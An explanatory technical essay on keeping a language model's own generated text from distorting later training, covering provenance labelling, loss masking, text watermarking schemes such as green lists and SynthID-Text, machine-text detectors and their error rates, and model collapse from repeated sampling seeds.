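If the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing, the odds that machine 3 is best, relative to any one other machine, should fall to a third of what they were (0.25/0.75). But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by six (0.6/0.1). The odds then double overall, so the model becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it.

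In one of three runs with this error, the model chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. In another run it settled mostly on machine 2, and it found the best machine in only one run. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it was mainly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

The paper extends the point to training data. If someone adds a large amount of a language model's text to a web corpus, relearning from that corpus only confirms the model's biases. The effect is small when other observations already reveal most of θ, and large when those observations are ambiguous.

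Masking does not mark a passage as another model's writing, so a model that reads the passage as context may take it for a person's testimony. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an observed word and the same word produced by the model as two different symbols. In a corpus, this means labelling the text that a model wrote.

### Labelling under contextualization

The 2026 Scientist AI papers require the entire dataset to be labelled. Bengio and colleagues call a dataset contextualized when its syntax marks every record as either a factual observation (a measurement, an executed computation or a proof) or a communication act, which records that a named agent uttered something, with the source, venue and time. When in doubt, the developer should record a communication act.

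In the paper's example, the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The dataset records only that the society made this statement. Similarly, Fornasiere and colleagues note that the Sun doesn't revolve around the Earth, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote that it does. Greetings and expressions of taste also become true records once they are attributed to a speaker.

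The truth of the claim becomes a latent variable, which nobody observed directly and the Predictor must infer. For every record of somebody asserting X, a component called the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations, alongside others such as the speaker lying or having misread a timetable. The Predictor then assigns probabilities to these explanations. Users and the Explainer therefore also use factual syntax to pose hypotheses whose truth is unknown.

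This scheme records a model's output as "model M wrote X on date T". Because a model's answer is also the output of an executed computation, which qualifies for factual syntax, a developer could mistakenly record X itself as a fact. The developer observed only that M returned X, so only that statement belongs in the factual category. If X itself is entered as a fact, the posterior gives it probability one, and no later evidence can lower it.

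The boundary between factual statements and communication acts is not entirely clear even for human sources. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among factual statements, but Bengio and colleagues say that scientific theories people communicate should be treated as communication acts. Treating them this way is safer because it leaves a mistaken theory open to correction.

These papers specify what contextualization must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. Bengio called the process a "truthification pipeline" in his 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, where a questioner asked how it would handle people deliberately planting false data. He answered that doubtful text would enter only as a statement found on a certain website on a certain date, or in a certain author's paper. Such a record is true whoever wrote the text, but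 it cannot prevent double counting if it omits that a model was the author.

*ScholarStack* (2026), a system for scientific research agents, already does something similar on a smaller scale. It stores each statement from a paper with its conditions and supporting sentences, without certifying that the statement is true. A language model extracts the statements, and a separate check tests whether each one is about the right subject and keeps the original qualifications.

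### Ten restatements of one source

Suppose the traveller thinks there is an even chance that the ferry's engine is faulty, and then a mechanic reports a fault. Mechanics like him report a fault 75% of the time when there is one and 25% of the time when there isn't, so his report has a likelihood ratio of 3. It raises the odds of a fault to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

A model trained on the report then writes ten articles saying that the engine is faulty. If a learner counts them as reports from ten more independent mechanics, it multiplies the odds by 3 for each article, reaching 3¹¹, or 177,147, to 1. If the dataset records that the articles derive from the report, the odds stay at 3 to 1, because the model would have written the same articles whether or not the engine was faulty.

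That calculation requires knowing or inferring what model M had learned from, as well as having the label "model M wrote this". If M had learned from the reports of two independent mechanics, the correct odds would be 9 to 1, however many articles it wrote. The definition of a communication act includes source, venue and time, but not the evidence behind the source. A developer can record which dataset each of its own models learned from, but the learner has to estimate this for a rival's model.

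Even a few missing labels can greatly inflate the odds. If one of the ten articles loses its label and counts as independent, the odds rise to 9 to 1, and if five do, they rise to 729 to 1. If the model writes 1,000 articles and a log search catches 97% of them, the remaining 30 raise the odds to more than 600 trillion to 1. A filter with an excellent detection rate can therefore still leave a posterior that is practically certain.

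The learner can limit this by allowing for unlabelled copies. Suppose each unlabelled article has a 50% chance of being a copy, which would report a fault whether or not there is one, and a 50% chance of coming from an independent mechanic. The probability that an article reports a fault is then 0.875 if the engine is faulty and 0.625 if it isn't, a ratio of 1.4 instead of 3. Ten such articles bring the odds to about 87 to 1. That is still far too high if all ten are copies, but much better than 177,147 to 1.

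A wrong label causes the opposite error. If a second mechanic files an independent report and a program labels it as the model's work, the odds stay at 3 to 1 when they should be 9 to 1. Deleting his report would have the same effect and might be irreversible, whereas a label can be corrected later.

### Whether models use the labels

The calculation assumes that the learner understands what a label implies. Real models learn this, if at all, from examples. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) raised the possibility that training could teach this without explicit instruction. Later experiments put source tags on ordinary web text.

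In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way reached the same average score on ten tests as an ordinary model trained on 50% more data.

The tags also influenced the finished model's answers. The model scored 60.9% on a common-sense test when the address of a trivia website came before the questions, compared with 53.6% when the address was that of the message board 4chan. It had evidently learned to associate different kinds of text with different sources.

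This is encouraging for labelling, but it doesn't show that the model judged reliability. Replacing every domain with a random string gave the same average score, so the benefit during training came from grouping documents by source, whatever the source's name. A model could learn to imitate each group well without learning which group was right about the ferry.

In a partial test of missing labels, Gao and colleagues tagged only the most common websites and marked the rest "unknown". The model kept roughly two thirds of the improvement. Each result came from a single training run, so small differences are uncertain.

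Their final phase trains the model on untagged text. Without it, the model scored an average of 50.3 when users supplied no tags, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. But if the tags recorded provenance, this phase would show the model unlabelled machine writing just before deployment. A developer could avoid this by using only text of known human origin in that phase.

Other studies disagree about which tags help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained on 60 billion tokens tagged with web addresses matched one trained on 100 billion tokens without tags, while quality and topic tags made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality and topic tags can help if they are detailed enough. A "human" or "machine" tag is very coarse, so it may do little for training speed. It could still be useful for the posterior, which none of these studies measured.

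Tags can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages with known grammars. Models trained with tags were worse than those trained without them at inferring a text's hidden type from a short prompt, but matched them when the prompt was longer. Apparently they had relied on the tag during training and learned less well how to infer the type from the text itself.

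More direct tests of trust give a model a source's claim in the prompt and state how reliable the source is. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with four options and told them that an independent predictor was right 25% of the time. At that rate the predictor's choice carries no information, so under Bayes' rule it should not have affected the models' answers. Both models still moved substantially towards the predictor's choice, even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 0%, which should have ruled that choice out.

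*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found large differences between models. It attributed wrong answers to a source and varied the source's stated reliability. These are its scores for susceptibility to the wrong answer:

| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

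How often Gemma followed the source depended strongly on the stated reliability, whereas Qwen followed it about equally often whatever the prompt said. Following a source described as 90% reliable can be sensible, so the high figures on the right are not necessarily mistakes. Qwen's flat row is more worrying, because a label would have little effect on a model that responds this way.

Explicit instructions don't reliably solve the problem either. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models summarized two sources after being told to ignore the unreliable one. In one comparison, the unreliable source still influenced 43% of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries and 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Newer models may do better, but the 2026 results suggest the weakness persists.

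All three tests concern what a model does with a label in its prompt. Training on millions of labelled records might teach a model to use labels better, especially if the objective rewards the correct posterior. The decisive experiment would be to train one model on a set of reports and another on the same reports plus labelled restatements, then compare their probabilities, which should agree if the labels work.

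Until someone shows this, loss masking is the safer treatment for passages that a log identifies as the model's own, because it doesn't depend on the model understanding a label. Also labelling the passage would help the model interpret the human replies around it, and the two methods are easy to combine, since Gao and colleagues already excluded their tags from the loss. The main disadvantage of masking is that, like deletion, it loses any new information in the passage. If the passage summarises a harbour notice, the developer should try to collect the notice itself, and keep the labelled summary as evidence only if the notice is unavailable.

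### Costs in tokens, engineering and freshness

Labels add proportionally more tokens when each one covers less text. A 20-token label adds 4% to a 500-token article but 80% to a 25-token sentence. Contextualization requires labels for individual claims wherever an article mixes several speakers, so it could nearly double the length of some texts.

Producing the labels may take more resources than storing them. Web addresses require no extra work because crawlers already record them. But when Gao and colleagues had a language model write a two- or three-word topic for each document, it took about 1,500 hours of GPU time, roughly as much as training their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Identifying every speaker and claim is harder than naming a topic.

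If a language model does this work, its output also becomes part of the training data. A systematic mistake, such as attributing a quoted opinion to the journalist who quoted it, would then appear throughout the dataset as verified records. Bengio and colleagues accept that contextualization may introduce rare errors, and recommend quality checks and more cautious predictions where the data are doubtful. Keeping the original text beside each rewritten record would let a developer repair errors found later.

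Their design has another drawback. They train the Predictor from random weights instead of starting from an existing language model, which would already have learned from text without contextualization. This avoids carrying over the patterns that model learned, but gives up the benefit of its expensive training. They do see a use for experiments that retrain an existing model on contextualized data.

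Developers can keep collecting new text while using masking or labelling. Once a program has checked new pages against the logs, the developer can add them to the next dataset, including news that older collections lack. But new pages also include text from rivals' models, and without a shared registry the developer has no log to check that text against.

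## Watermarks that mark a model's text when it is generated

A log of a model's outputs gets harder to search as it grows, and it consists of people's conversations. A watermark instead marks the text itself. The developer uses a secret key to steer some of the random choices a model makes as it writes, and a detector with the same key can later test whether a passage fits those choices. The watermark is a pattern in the words, so unlike signed metadata, it stays with the text when the text is copied.

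### Green lists and the z-score

A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed marking text by biasing this draw. A hash function turns the key and the preceding token into a number that seeds a pseudorandom generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same seed. The program uses this sequence to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely before drawing. It makes a new split for each token.

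The nudge is a number δ that the program adds to each green token's logit, the raw score from which the model calculates a probability. With δ = 2, the odds of a green token relative to a red one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the chatbot is equally likely to write that the ferry was "late" or "delayed", and only "late" is green, the probability of "late" rises from 50% to 88%. If "Obama" has a 99.9% probability after "Barack" and is red while everything else is green, its probability falls only to 99.3%. The nudge therefore rarely changes a word that has no good substitute.

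To test a passage, the detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. A person who writes without knowing the lists uses green tokens only as often as chance predicts. If the green list contains a fraction γ of the vocabulary and the passage has T tokens, chance predicts γT green ones. The z-score measures how many standard deviations the actual count G lies above that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

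In the paper's example, γ is 0.25 and a passage of 36 tokens contains 28 green ones, compared with the 9 expected by chance. The standard deviation is √6.75, or about 2.6, so z is about 7.3. The paper gives the probability of this happening by chance as 6 in 100 trillion. That figure relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is poor so far from the mean. An exact binomial calculation gives about 1 in 20 billion. The difference is unimportant when checking a single essay but might matter to a developer scanning billions of pages.

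At a threshold of z = 4, the method wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 human texts. With half the vocabulary green, the team detected 98.4% of 200-token texts that a small model had written from news prompts. In the earlier example of 100,000 crawled pages, 1,000 of them by the model, a log search flagged 970 of the model's pages and 990 human ones. A watermark with these error rates would flag 984 of the model's pages and 3 human ones. This comparison favors the watermark, because the log search had to find paraphrases and the watermark was tested on unedited text.

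Losing the human pages that a watermark detector flags also does less harm than losing those a log search flags, because the green lists are unrelated to meaning and false positives occur mostly by chance. Repetitive writing is an exception. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that uses the full name thirty times has thirty green tokens from the name alone. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once.

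### Marks that preserve the average

A developer can also watermark text without making any word more likely on average across all possible keys. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) traces these methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

To choose each token, the Gumbel watermark draws a positive random number q for every candidate from an exponential distribution with an average of 1, then picks the candidate with the highest ratio of probability to draw, p/q. Suppose the model gives "late" a probability of 0.44 and "on time" 0.56, and their draws are 0.3 and 0.9. The ratios are 1.47 and 0.62, so the model writes "late". *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) explains why this method picks every token with exactly the probability the model gave it. Some ordinary text-generation software uses the same method with fresh draws each time. The watermark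 instead derives the draws from the key and the preceding tokens, so that a detector can recompute them.

The detector then checks whether the chosen tokens had unusually low draws. In human text, the draws average 1. In watermarked text, a chosen token with probability p has an average draw of p, because the winning ratio of draw to probability, q/p, averages 1 whatever the probabilities are. A token is therefore good evidence of a watermark if the model gave it a 10% probability, but no evidence if the model gave it 100%.

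*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method, which chooses each token through a tournament. A seed computed from the key and the last four tokens determines several scoring functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. With three functions, the program draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, pairs them at random and keeps the one in each pair that scores higher on the first function, breaking ties at random. The four winners compete on the second function and the two remaining candidates on the third, and the program writes the final winner. To detect the watermark, a program averages the scores of a passage's tokens. The average should be about 0.5 for ordinary text and higher for marked text.

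One round of the tournament changes a token's probability from p to p(1 + g − G), where g is the token's own score and G is the total probability of all tokens that score 1. If "late" scores 1 and "on time" scores 0, the probability of "late" rises from 44% to 69%. If the scores are reversed, it falls to 19%, and if they are equal, it stays at 44%. The four combinations of scores are equally likely, so the probability of "late" averages 44%. Only a match between two candidates preserves this average, and larger matches distort it but leave a stronger mark.

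Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. They compared about 20 million marked and unmarked responses from Google's Gemini chatbot. Users' thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Marking slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 0.57%. At the same text length, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than the Gumbel watermark, especially when the model had few plausible words to choose from.

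### Short, predictable and rewritten text

Evidence for a watermark grows slowly with the length of the text. With half the vocabulary green, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that about 80% of the tokens in marked text were green. At that rate, z is 0.6 × √T for a text of T tokens, so a typical passage needs about 45 tokens to reach the threshold of 4. A 20-token post about the ferry would typically score 2.7 and be classified as human-written. If a Predictor returns only "0.05", its output is too short to hold a watermark.

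Predictable text must be much longer for the watermark to be detected. If only 60% of the tokens are green, a typical passage reaches the threshold at 400 tokens. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work, where only "Mathematica" can correctly follow "Principia", so the watermark cannot affect the choice of word. Code also allows fewer free choices than most prose. The texts that Kirchenbauer and colleagues failed to detect typically contained human writing that the model had memorized. A learner could treat such a copy as independent confirmation of the original, although ordinary deduplication should catch most of these copies.

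A test of a long page can also miss a marked passage within it. A 50-token passage with 40 green tokens scores 4.2 on its own, but only about 0.9 as part of a 1,000-token article that is otherwise human-written. A developer should therefore test passages as well as whole pages, and accept more false positives from the extra tests.

Rewriting replaces the word choices that carry the mark. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the mark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. The machine text that remains after a watermark filter is therefore a biased sample, with a high proportion of one-line reviews, stock phrases and retold claims.

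### What the key tells its holder

Most uses of watermarks require someone other than the model's developer to recognize machine text. Keeping a training target clean is easier in this respect, because the developer mainly needs to recognize its own model's outputs and already has the key. It can discard the conversations as long as it keeps the key. Detection also takes little compute, since it doesn't involve running the model.

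The developer has to keep every key it has used, because old text can reappear years later. If each version of the model has its own key, a match also identifies the version. The developer can then record that "model M wrote X" and look up which dataset M learned from. But testing ten keys instead of one raises the false positive rate from about 3 in 100,000 to about 30 in 100,000.

A watermark match shows that the model chose the words, but the information may have come from someone else. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that people often use Claude to proofread, translate or summarize. If a harbourmaster has Claude translate a notice, Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the mark may be strong even though the information came from the harbourmaster.

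A mark can also spread to text that the marked model didn't write. *Watermarking Needs Input Repetition Masking* (2025) found that an unmarked model responding to marked text in a conversation could pick up the mark by repeating parts of what it had read. The effect disappeared when the detector ignored sequences that also occurred in the input. Someone who quotes a chatbot at length to correct it could probably trigger a detector in the same way. A developer who has the whole discussion can exclude the quotation and keep the correction.

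### Adoption and marking rules in late 2026

Google was using SynthID-Text in Gemini by October 2024. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would use a version of the same method. It now lists current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as watermarked worldwide. It also lists several older models as watermarked, but their marks may be unreliable if a user changes the sampling settings. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) reports that in October the company began extending its provenance marking to text in the EU.

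European law is the main reason for this change. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to add machine-readable marks to certain outputs, with a transition period for systems launched earlier. The news site Silicon Canals points out that the law doesn't prescribe a single watermark. About 190 organizations have signed the accompanying code of practice.

Visible labels have a much narrower scope. According to *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude’s text*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the EU duty to disclose AI-generated text generally covers only published text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if a person reviews the text and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A crawler will therefore find plenty of machine-generated text with no visible label.

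China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on generated text and hidden ones in file metadata, but only encourage watermarks. California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026 and requires hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but not in text.

These rules do little to help a developer find a rival's text. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and for selected companies that need to check their own Claude outputs. A shared service could report matches without revealing keys. It would still miss text from models whose weights are public, because whoever runs such a model controls how it samples words and can leave the watermark out. It would also miss text generated before developers adopted watermarks, which for Claude means several years of text.

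### The value of an imperfect label

Kanabar and Gastpar use effective sample size to measure how much human data a developer can recover with a detector that makes mistakes. As described earlier, n records with a human share of a are worth about n·a² clean human samples without labels and n·a with perfect labels.

The square comes from having to subtract the model's contribution. If the developer knows a and the previous model's probabilities, it can subtract the model's expected contribution and divide the remainder by a. If a is 0.1, this division makes the random noise ten times larger and its variance a hundred times larger.

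A watermark detector helps by sorting the records into two piles with different human shares. Each pile is worth the square of its human count, divided by its total size. If a tenth of a million records are human and the detector mislabels 10% of each kind, the "human" pile contains 90,000 human records and 90,000 machine ones, so it is worth 90,000² / 180,000, or 45,000. The "machine" pile contains 10,000 human records out of 820,000 and adds only about 122.

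The same calculation gives the other figures for a million records:

| Human share | No labels | 10% error | 1% error | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 45,122 | 90,751 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 751 | 4,950 | 10,000 |

A detector with a 1% error rate recovers 91% of what perfect labels would when a tenth of the records are human, about half when one in a hundred is, and only 9% when one in a thousand is. When machine records heavily outnumber human ones, even the small fraction mislabeled as human can outnumber the records that are actually human.

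In the paper's notation, a watermark multiplies n·a² by 1 + χ², where χ² measures how much the detector's results for human records differ from its results for the whole mixture. Perfect labels would multiply it by 1/a, where a is the human share of the mixture. Kanabar and Gastpar prove that a real detector's factor cannot exceed 1/max(a, ε), where ε is the lowest ratio, across all possible detector results, of a result's frequency among machine records to its frequency among human ones. For a detector that is wrong 1% of the time, ε is about 0.01, so the factor cannot exceed about 99, even when perfect labels would give 10,000. To keep up with perfect labels as the human share falls, the rate at which machine text passes as human must therefore fall at least as fast.

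False positives do much less harm than missed machine text. Suppose that one record in a hundred is human and a strict threshold flags no human text but misses 2% of machine text. The million records are then as useful as about 3,400 clean samples. A looser threshold that flags 10% of human text but misses only 0.2% of machine text raises this to about 7,400, even though it wrongly flags 1,000 human records. A developer cleaning a scarce supply of human text should therefore usually choose the looser threshold, although a university checking essays for cheating would want the strict one.

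The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that each record is an independent draw from a fixed, finite set of possibilities, and that the developer knows the human share and the detector's error rates. It also assumes that every machine record comes from the previous model, and that the watermark doesn't noticeably change what that model writes. The results describe the worst-case squared error up to constant factors, and the upper and lower bounds can differ when synthetic data grow extremely fast.

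At least two of these assumptions fail for real watermarks. Text from rival models carries no mark that the developer can read, so the detector labels all of it "human". The detector also misses short and predictable text more often, so its errors depend on content. The figures in the table are therefore probably optimistic for web data.

They also assume that the developer makes the correct adjustment. In the table's lower row, a detector with a 10% error rate labels 108,000 records as human, but together they are only as informative as about 750 clean samples. If the developer counts them all as human, the posterior's standard deviation is twelve times too small.

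Kanabar and Gastpar also analyse a cruder mark. In some rounds, the developer releases a model that always gives the same randomly chosen answer. Any other answer in the next batch must then have come from a person. This can improve the estimate when the usual methods fall short, but few people would use such a model as a chatbot.

### Repeated sampling noise

Watermarking makes a model's random choices repeatable, and repeating them can do serious damage when a model learns from its own text. Liu and Han found this in experiments with eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, a filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on those.

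They generated the text with vLLM, a program for running language models that picks tokens by the race described above. If a user uses one seed for a whole batch, vLLM uses the same draws at the same position in every text. It then picks a token with a very low draw at that position in many unrelated texts. In one model's first batch, the word "in" appeared at the same position in 262 of 800 texts, when about 5 would have been normal.

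Training on these texts makes the winning tokens more probable. If the next generation reuses the seed, the same tokens get the same low draws and win even more often. The researchers measured the damage by the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique, which started at 0.98 or higher. These were the results after three generations:

| Same draws across the batch | Same draws every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
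|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Yes | No | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| No | Yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| No | No | 0.999 | 1.000 |

In the smaller model's worst run, the phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" spread from 2 of 800 texts to all 800. Giving each text its own seed afterwards only reduced the phrase to 46% of the model's outputs. At a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes unlikely words rarer, reusing the seed caused no additional loss of variety.

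This is a reason to be careful with reports of very fast model collapse. Liu and Han found the same seeding pattern in a published experiment by Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues. In one released dataset, three quarters of the rows were texts that each occurred 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han don't claim that this explains the experiment's results, and they didn't check other studies. Self-training still wasn't safe with separate seeds. Five of their eight models drifted slowly, and the other three became incoherent.

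Liu and Han didn't test a watermark, so we don't know whether one can cause this kind of collapse, but the conditions for it are present in a weaker form. If a SynthID-Text key raises the probability of "late" from 44% to 69% after a particular four tokens, it does so in every conversation where those four tokens occur, and again in the next training round unless the developer changes the key. But the draws depend on the preceding tokens instead of the position in the text, so unrelated texts seldom share them. A green list that depends on only one preceding token is riskier, because it would favour the same half of the vocabulary after every "the".

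Changing the key between training rounds should reduce the danger if the developer keeps the old keys for detection, but it may not eliminate it. When Liu and Han changed the shared seed in every generation, one phrase still spread to 15% of texts in one of three longer runs, and another phrase spread to 30% in a second run. Removing marked text before training is probably the better protection, because the text that the key influenced most is also the easiest to detect.

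### Traces in models trained on marked text

If marked text still gets into the training data, it can leave a trace in the next model. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that a developer can detect whether someone fine-tuned another model on its watermarked outputs. Without a watermark, this is difficult in the most realistic scenarios. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the trace was detectable when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The probability of getting such a result by chance was below 1 in 100,000.

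A developer could use this to check its own filtering. It would train the new model, generate text from it without a watermark and run the detector on that text with the old key. A high score would show that marked text had got through. A low score would be less informative, because a leak much smaller than 5% of the training set can still distort a posterior. In the example of the ferry's engine, 30 missed articles were enough to push the posterior probability of a fault close to 1.

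Models can learn to write watermarked text themselves. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) trained student models to imitate a watermarked teacher. The students' own text then carried a highly detectable watermark, although they needed many more examples to learn watermarks that distort the text very little. Further training on ordinary text removed this ability. If a rival trains a model on a company's watermarked text, that model's writing might therefore set off the company's detector. The label "model M wrote this" would then be wrong, but the company could still learn from the match that its model's claims were returning through a rival.

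A model can also influence its successor without supplying any text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the student received the teacher's numerical scores for its own answers but never the teacher's answers. It still acquired a mark in the form of its answers and in how it solved problems, and the mark remained detectable after further training. Removing every marked sentence from the training data therefore can't stop an old model from influencing a new one whose answers it grades. Developers also need a record of which models supplied the grades.

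## Detectors that filter unmarked machine text

Logs and watermarks miss much of the machine text on the web, especially text from other developers' models. A detector can check any page because it works from the wording alone, but it makes more mistakes than logs or watermarks do. At best, it shows that some model probably wrote the page, without identifying the model. The developer then can't look up that model's training data, so the practical choice is to delete the page or give it less weight.

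### Trained classifiers and predictability tests

A trained classifier is a language model further trained on labelled examples to tell human text from machine text. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, built one from ModernBERT, a small, fast model. Their examples covered ten domains and the output of 27 language models. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a random machine text gets a higher score than a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5. The ModernBERT classifier reached 0.986 on text like its training examples and 0.943 on four unfamiliar domains with machine text by GPT-4. A classifier built from an older model, RoBERTa, did almost as well on the familiar text but fell to 0.846 on the unfamiliar text.

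A predictability test needs no labelled examples. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model, which can be a different model from the one that wrote it. Han, Xu and Cai (2026), in *When Less is More*, use a simple version:

score = average of (L − E) over all tokens.

Here L is the scoring model's logarithmic penalty for the token that actually appears, and E is the expected penalty under the model's probabilities. If the model gives "late" a probability of 44% and "on time" 56%, the penalties are 0.821 and 0.580, and the expected penalty is 0.686. Writing "late" adds 0.135 to the total, and writing "on time" subtracts 0.106. A writer who picked words with exactly the model's probabilities would average zero, and one who favoured probable words would score below zero. In a test on news articles, human text averaged about zero and GPT-4o's text about −0.2.

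The difference shrinks as models improve. When the old model GPT-2-XL did the scoring, the AUC was 0.82 for text by Gemini-2.5, 0.74 for DeepSeek-V4 and only 0.64 for Claude-4. Newer models have since replaced all three. Techniques that work on old models can also fail on new ones. Ignoring the most predictable half of the tokens raised the average AUC from 0.85 to 0.93 for five older models, but lowered it for GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo. If a model's probabilities matched human writing perfectly and a program sampled from them faithfully, a detector could not tell the output from human text.

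A developer looking for its own model's text has an advantage because it can score a page with the model that may have written it. This raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.99 for the same five older models. The gain is a good reason to keep the weights of retired models, although it may be smaller for current models.

### Scores for a whole corpus

Errors on single documents partly average out over a large collection. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, therefore score a corpus, or a shard (a smaller batch of documents), on three features:

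- Lexical diversity, such as the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, which tends to fall in machine text.
- The tail of the frequency distribution, meaning how quickly counts drop from common phrases to rare ones. Machine text tends to have fewer rare phrases.
- Disagreement between three small language models about how predictable each document is. They tend to disagree less about machine text.

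The program compares these features with those of a reference sample from before generative models were common. It combines them into a Mahalanobis distance,

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)),

where f is the corpus's three features, μ is their average in clean text and Σ records how they vary together. The distance counts standard deviations while allowing for overlap between features. If two features are each two standard deviations too high, the distance is 2.8 when they are unrelated, but 2.1 when their correlation is 0.8, because the second feature then adds little evidence.

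The results so far are weak. In the main test, Myakala and colleagues built 36 tiny corpora from a few ordinary sentences and some repetitive templates, then checked whether the score ranked them by their share of template text. The rank correlation was 0.930, but lexical diversity alone reached 0.969. The team notes that repetitive templates are easy for a diversity measure to detect and that fluent machine text would be harder. On actual model output, the AUC for single documents ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, but each figure comes from only 12 human and 12 machine documents.

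When the team set the threshold using the same 15 documents that defined clean text, the program wrongly flagged 21% of legal, clinical and encyclopedic documents, although the target was 5%. Using 100 separate documents instead brought the rate in every domain to between 4% and 7%. Most of these documents also came from templates, so real contracts and medical notes might behave differently. The team notes that it didn't test plain-language material or writing by non-native speakers, two kinds of human writing that a diversity measure could easily penalize.

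The team also deleted the highest-scoring shards from a corpus that was 70% machine text and tested whether a model trained on the rest could recall eight invented facts. Training on the untouched corpus had already taught the model at least seven of them, so the deletions could barely improve recall. Once the team had removed 75% of the shards, it was deleting the facts too, and recall fell to six in one version of the test and five in the other.

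A corpus score can show a developer that one batch is worse than another, but it can't identify the chatbot's two posts in a harbour log. It is also slow to compute. The three small models took between 3,700 and 7,000 hours per billion tokens on an ordinary processor. Running them only on borderline shards cut this time by 62%, and graphics processors would probably cut it much further.

### Error rates on real pages

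Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, compared detectors on labelled text before using two of them on 5.1 million web pages. One was Open Pangram, a classifier built on a Llama model with three billion parameters. The other was Binoculars, a predictability test that compares the predictions of two related models, to allow for subjects on which any text would be surprising. The team set the thresholds so that each detector wrongly flagged about 1% of human text in a benchmark. They then caught these shares of machine text:

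| Text | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English, fully machine-written | 72% | 73% |
| English, written jointly by people and models | 94% | 34% |
| Other languages, fully machine-written | 36% | 15% |

Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same company as Open Pangram, caught about 87% of the text in the first row and 71% in the third. Open Pangram may have done better on the joint texts because they involved current models, whereas most of the fully machine-written text came from models from around 2023.

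Open Pangram's false positive rate was higher than 1% on web pages. The team measured it again on pages that Common Crawl had collected before 2022, when machine text was rare. The detector flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates set off the detector. The high error rate seems to be a weakness of Open Pangram more than of detectors in general. In a sample of 20,100 of these pages, Open Pangram flagged 1,593 and Pangram 4 flagged two. But Pangram charges by the word for Pangram 4, its commercial detector, so the team could afford to run it only on samples.

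Short text is difficult for detectors, as it is for watermarks. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested Binoculars on texts of different lengths. On texts of up to ten words, it caught 62% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged 35% of the human ones. Between 11 and 50 words, it caught 97% but still flagged 18% of human texts, and above 50 words it was nearly perfect. Placing the same machine text inside a web page's HTML code cut Binoculars' detection rate from 100% to 89%. An earlier commercial version of Pangram handled both short text and HTML better, but it didn't recognize text from two OpenAI models that predate chatbots.

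Filtering out text that a person and a model wrote together doesn't always improve the training targets. In the essays and papers that Visokay and colleagues used, models had typically written 77% of the words, but deleting such a text also removes any facts the person supplied.

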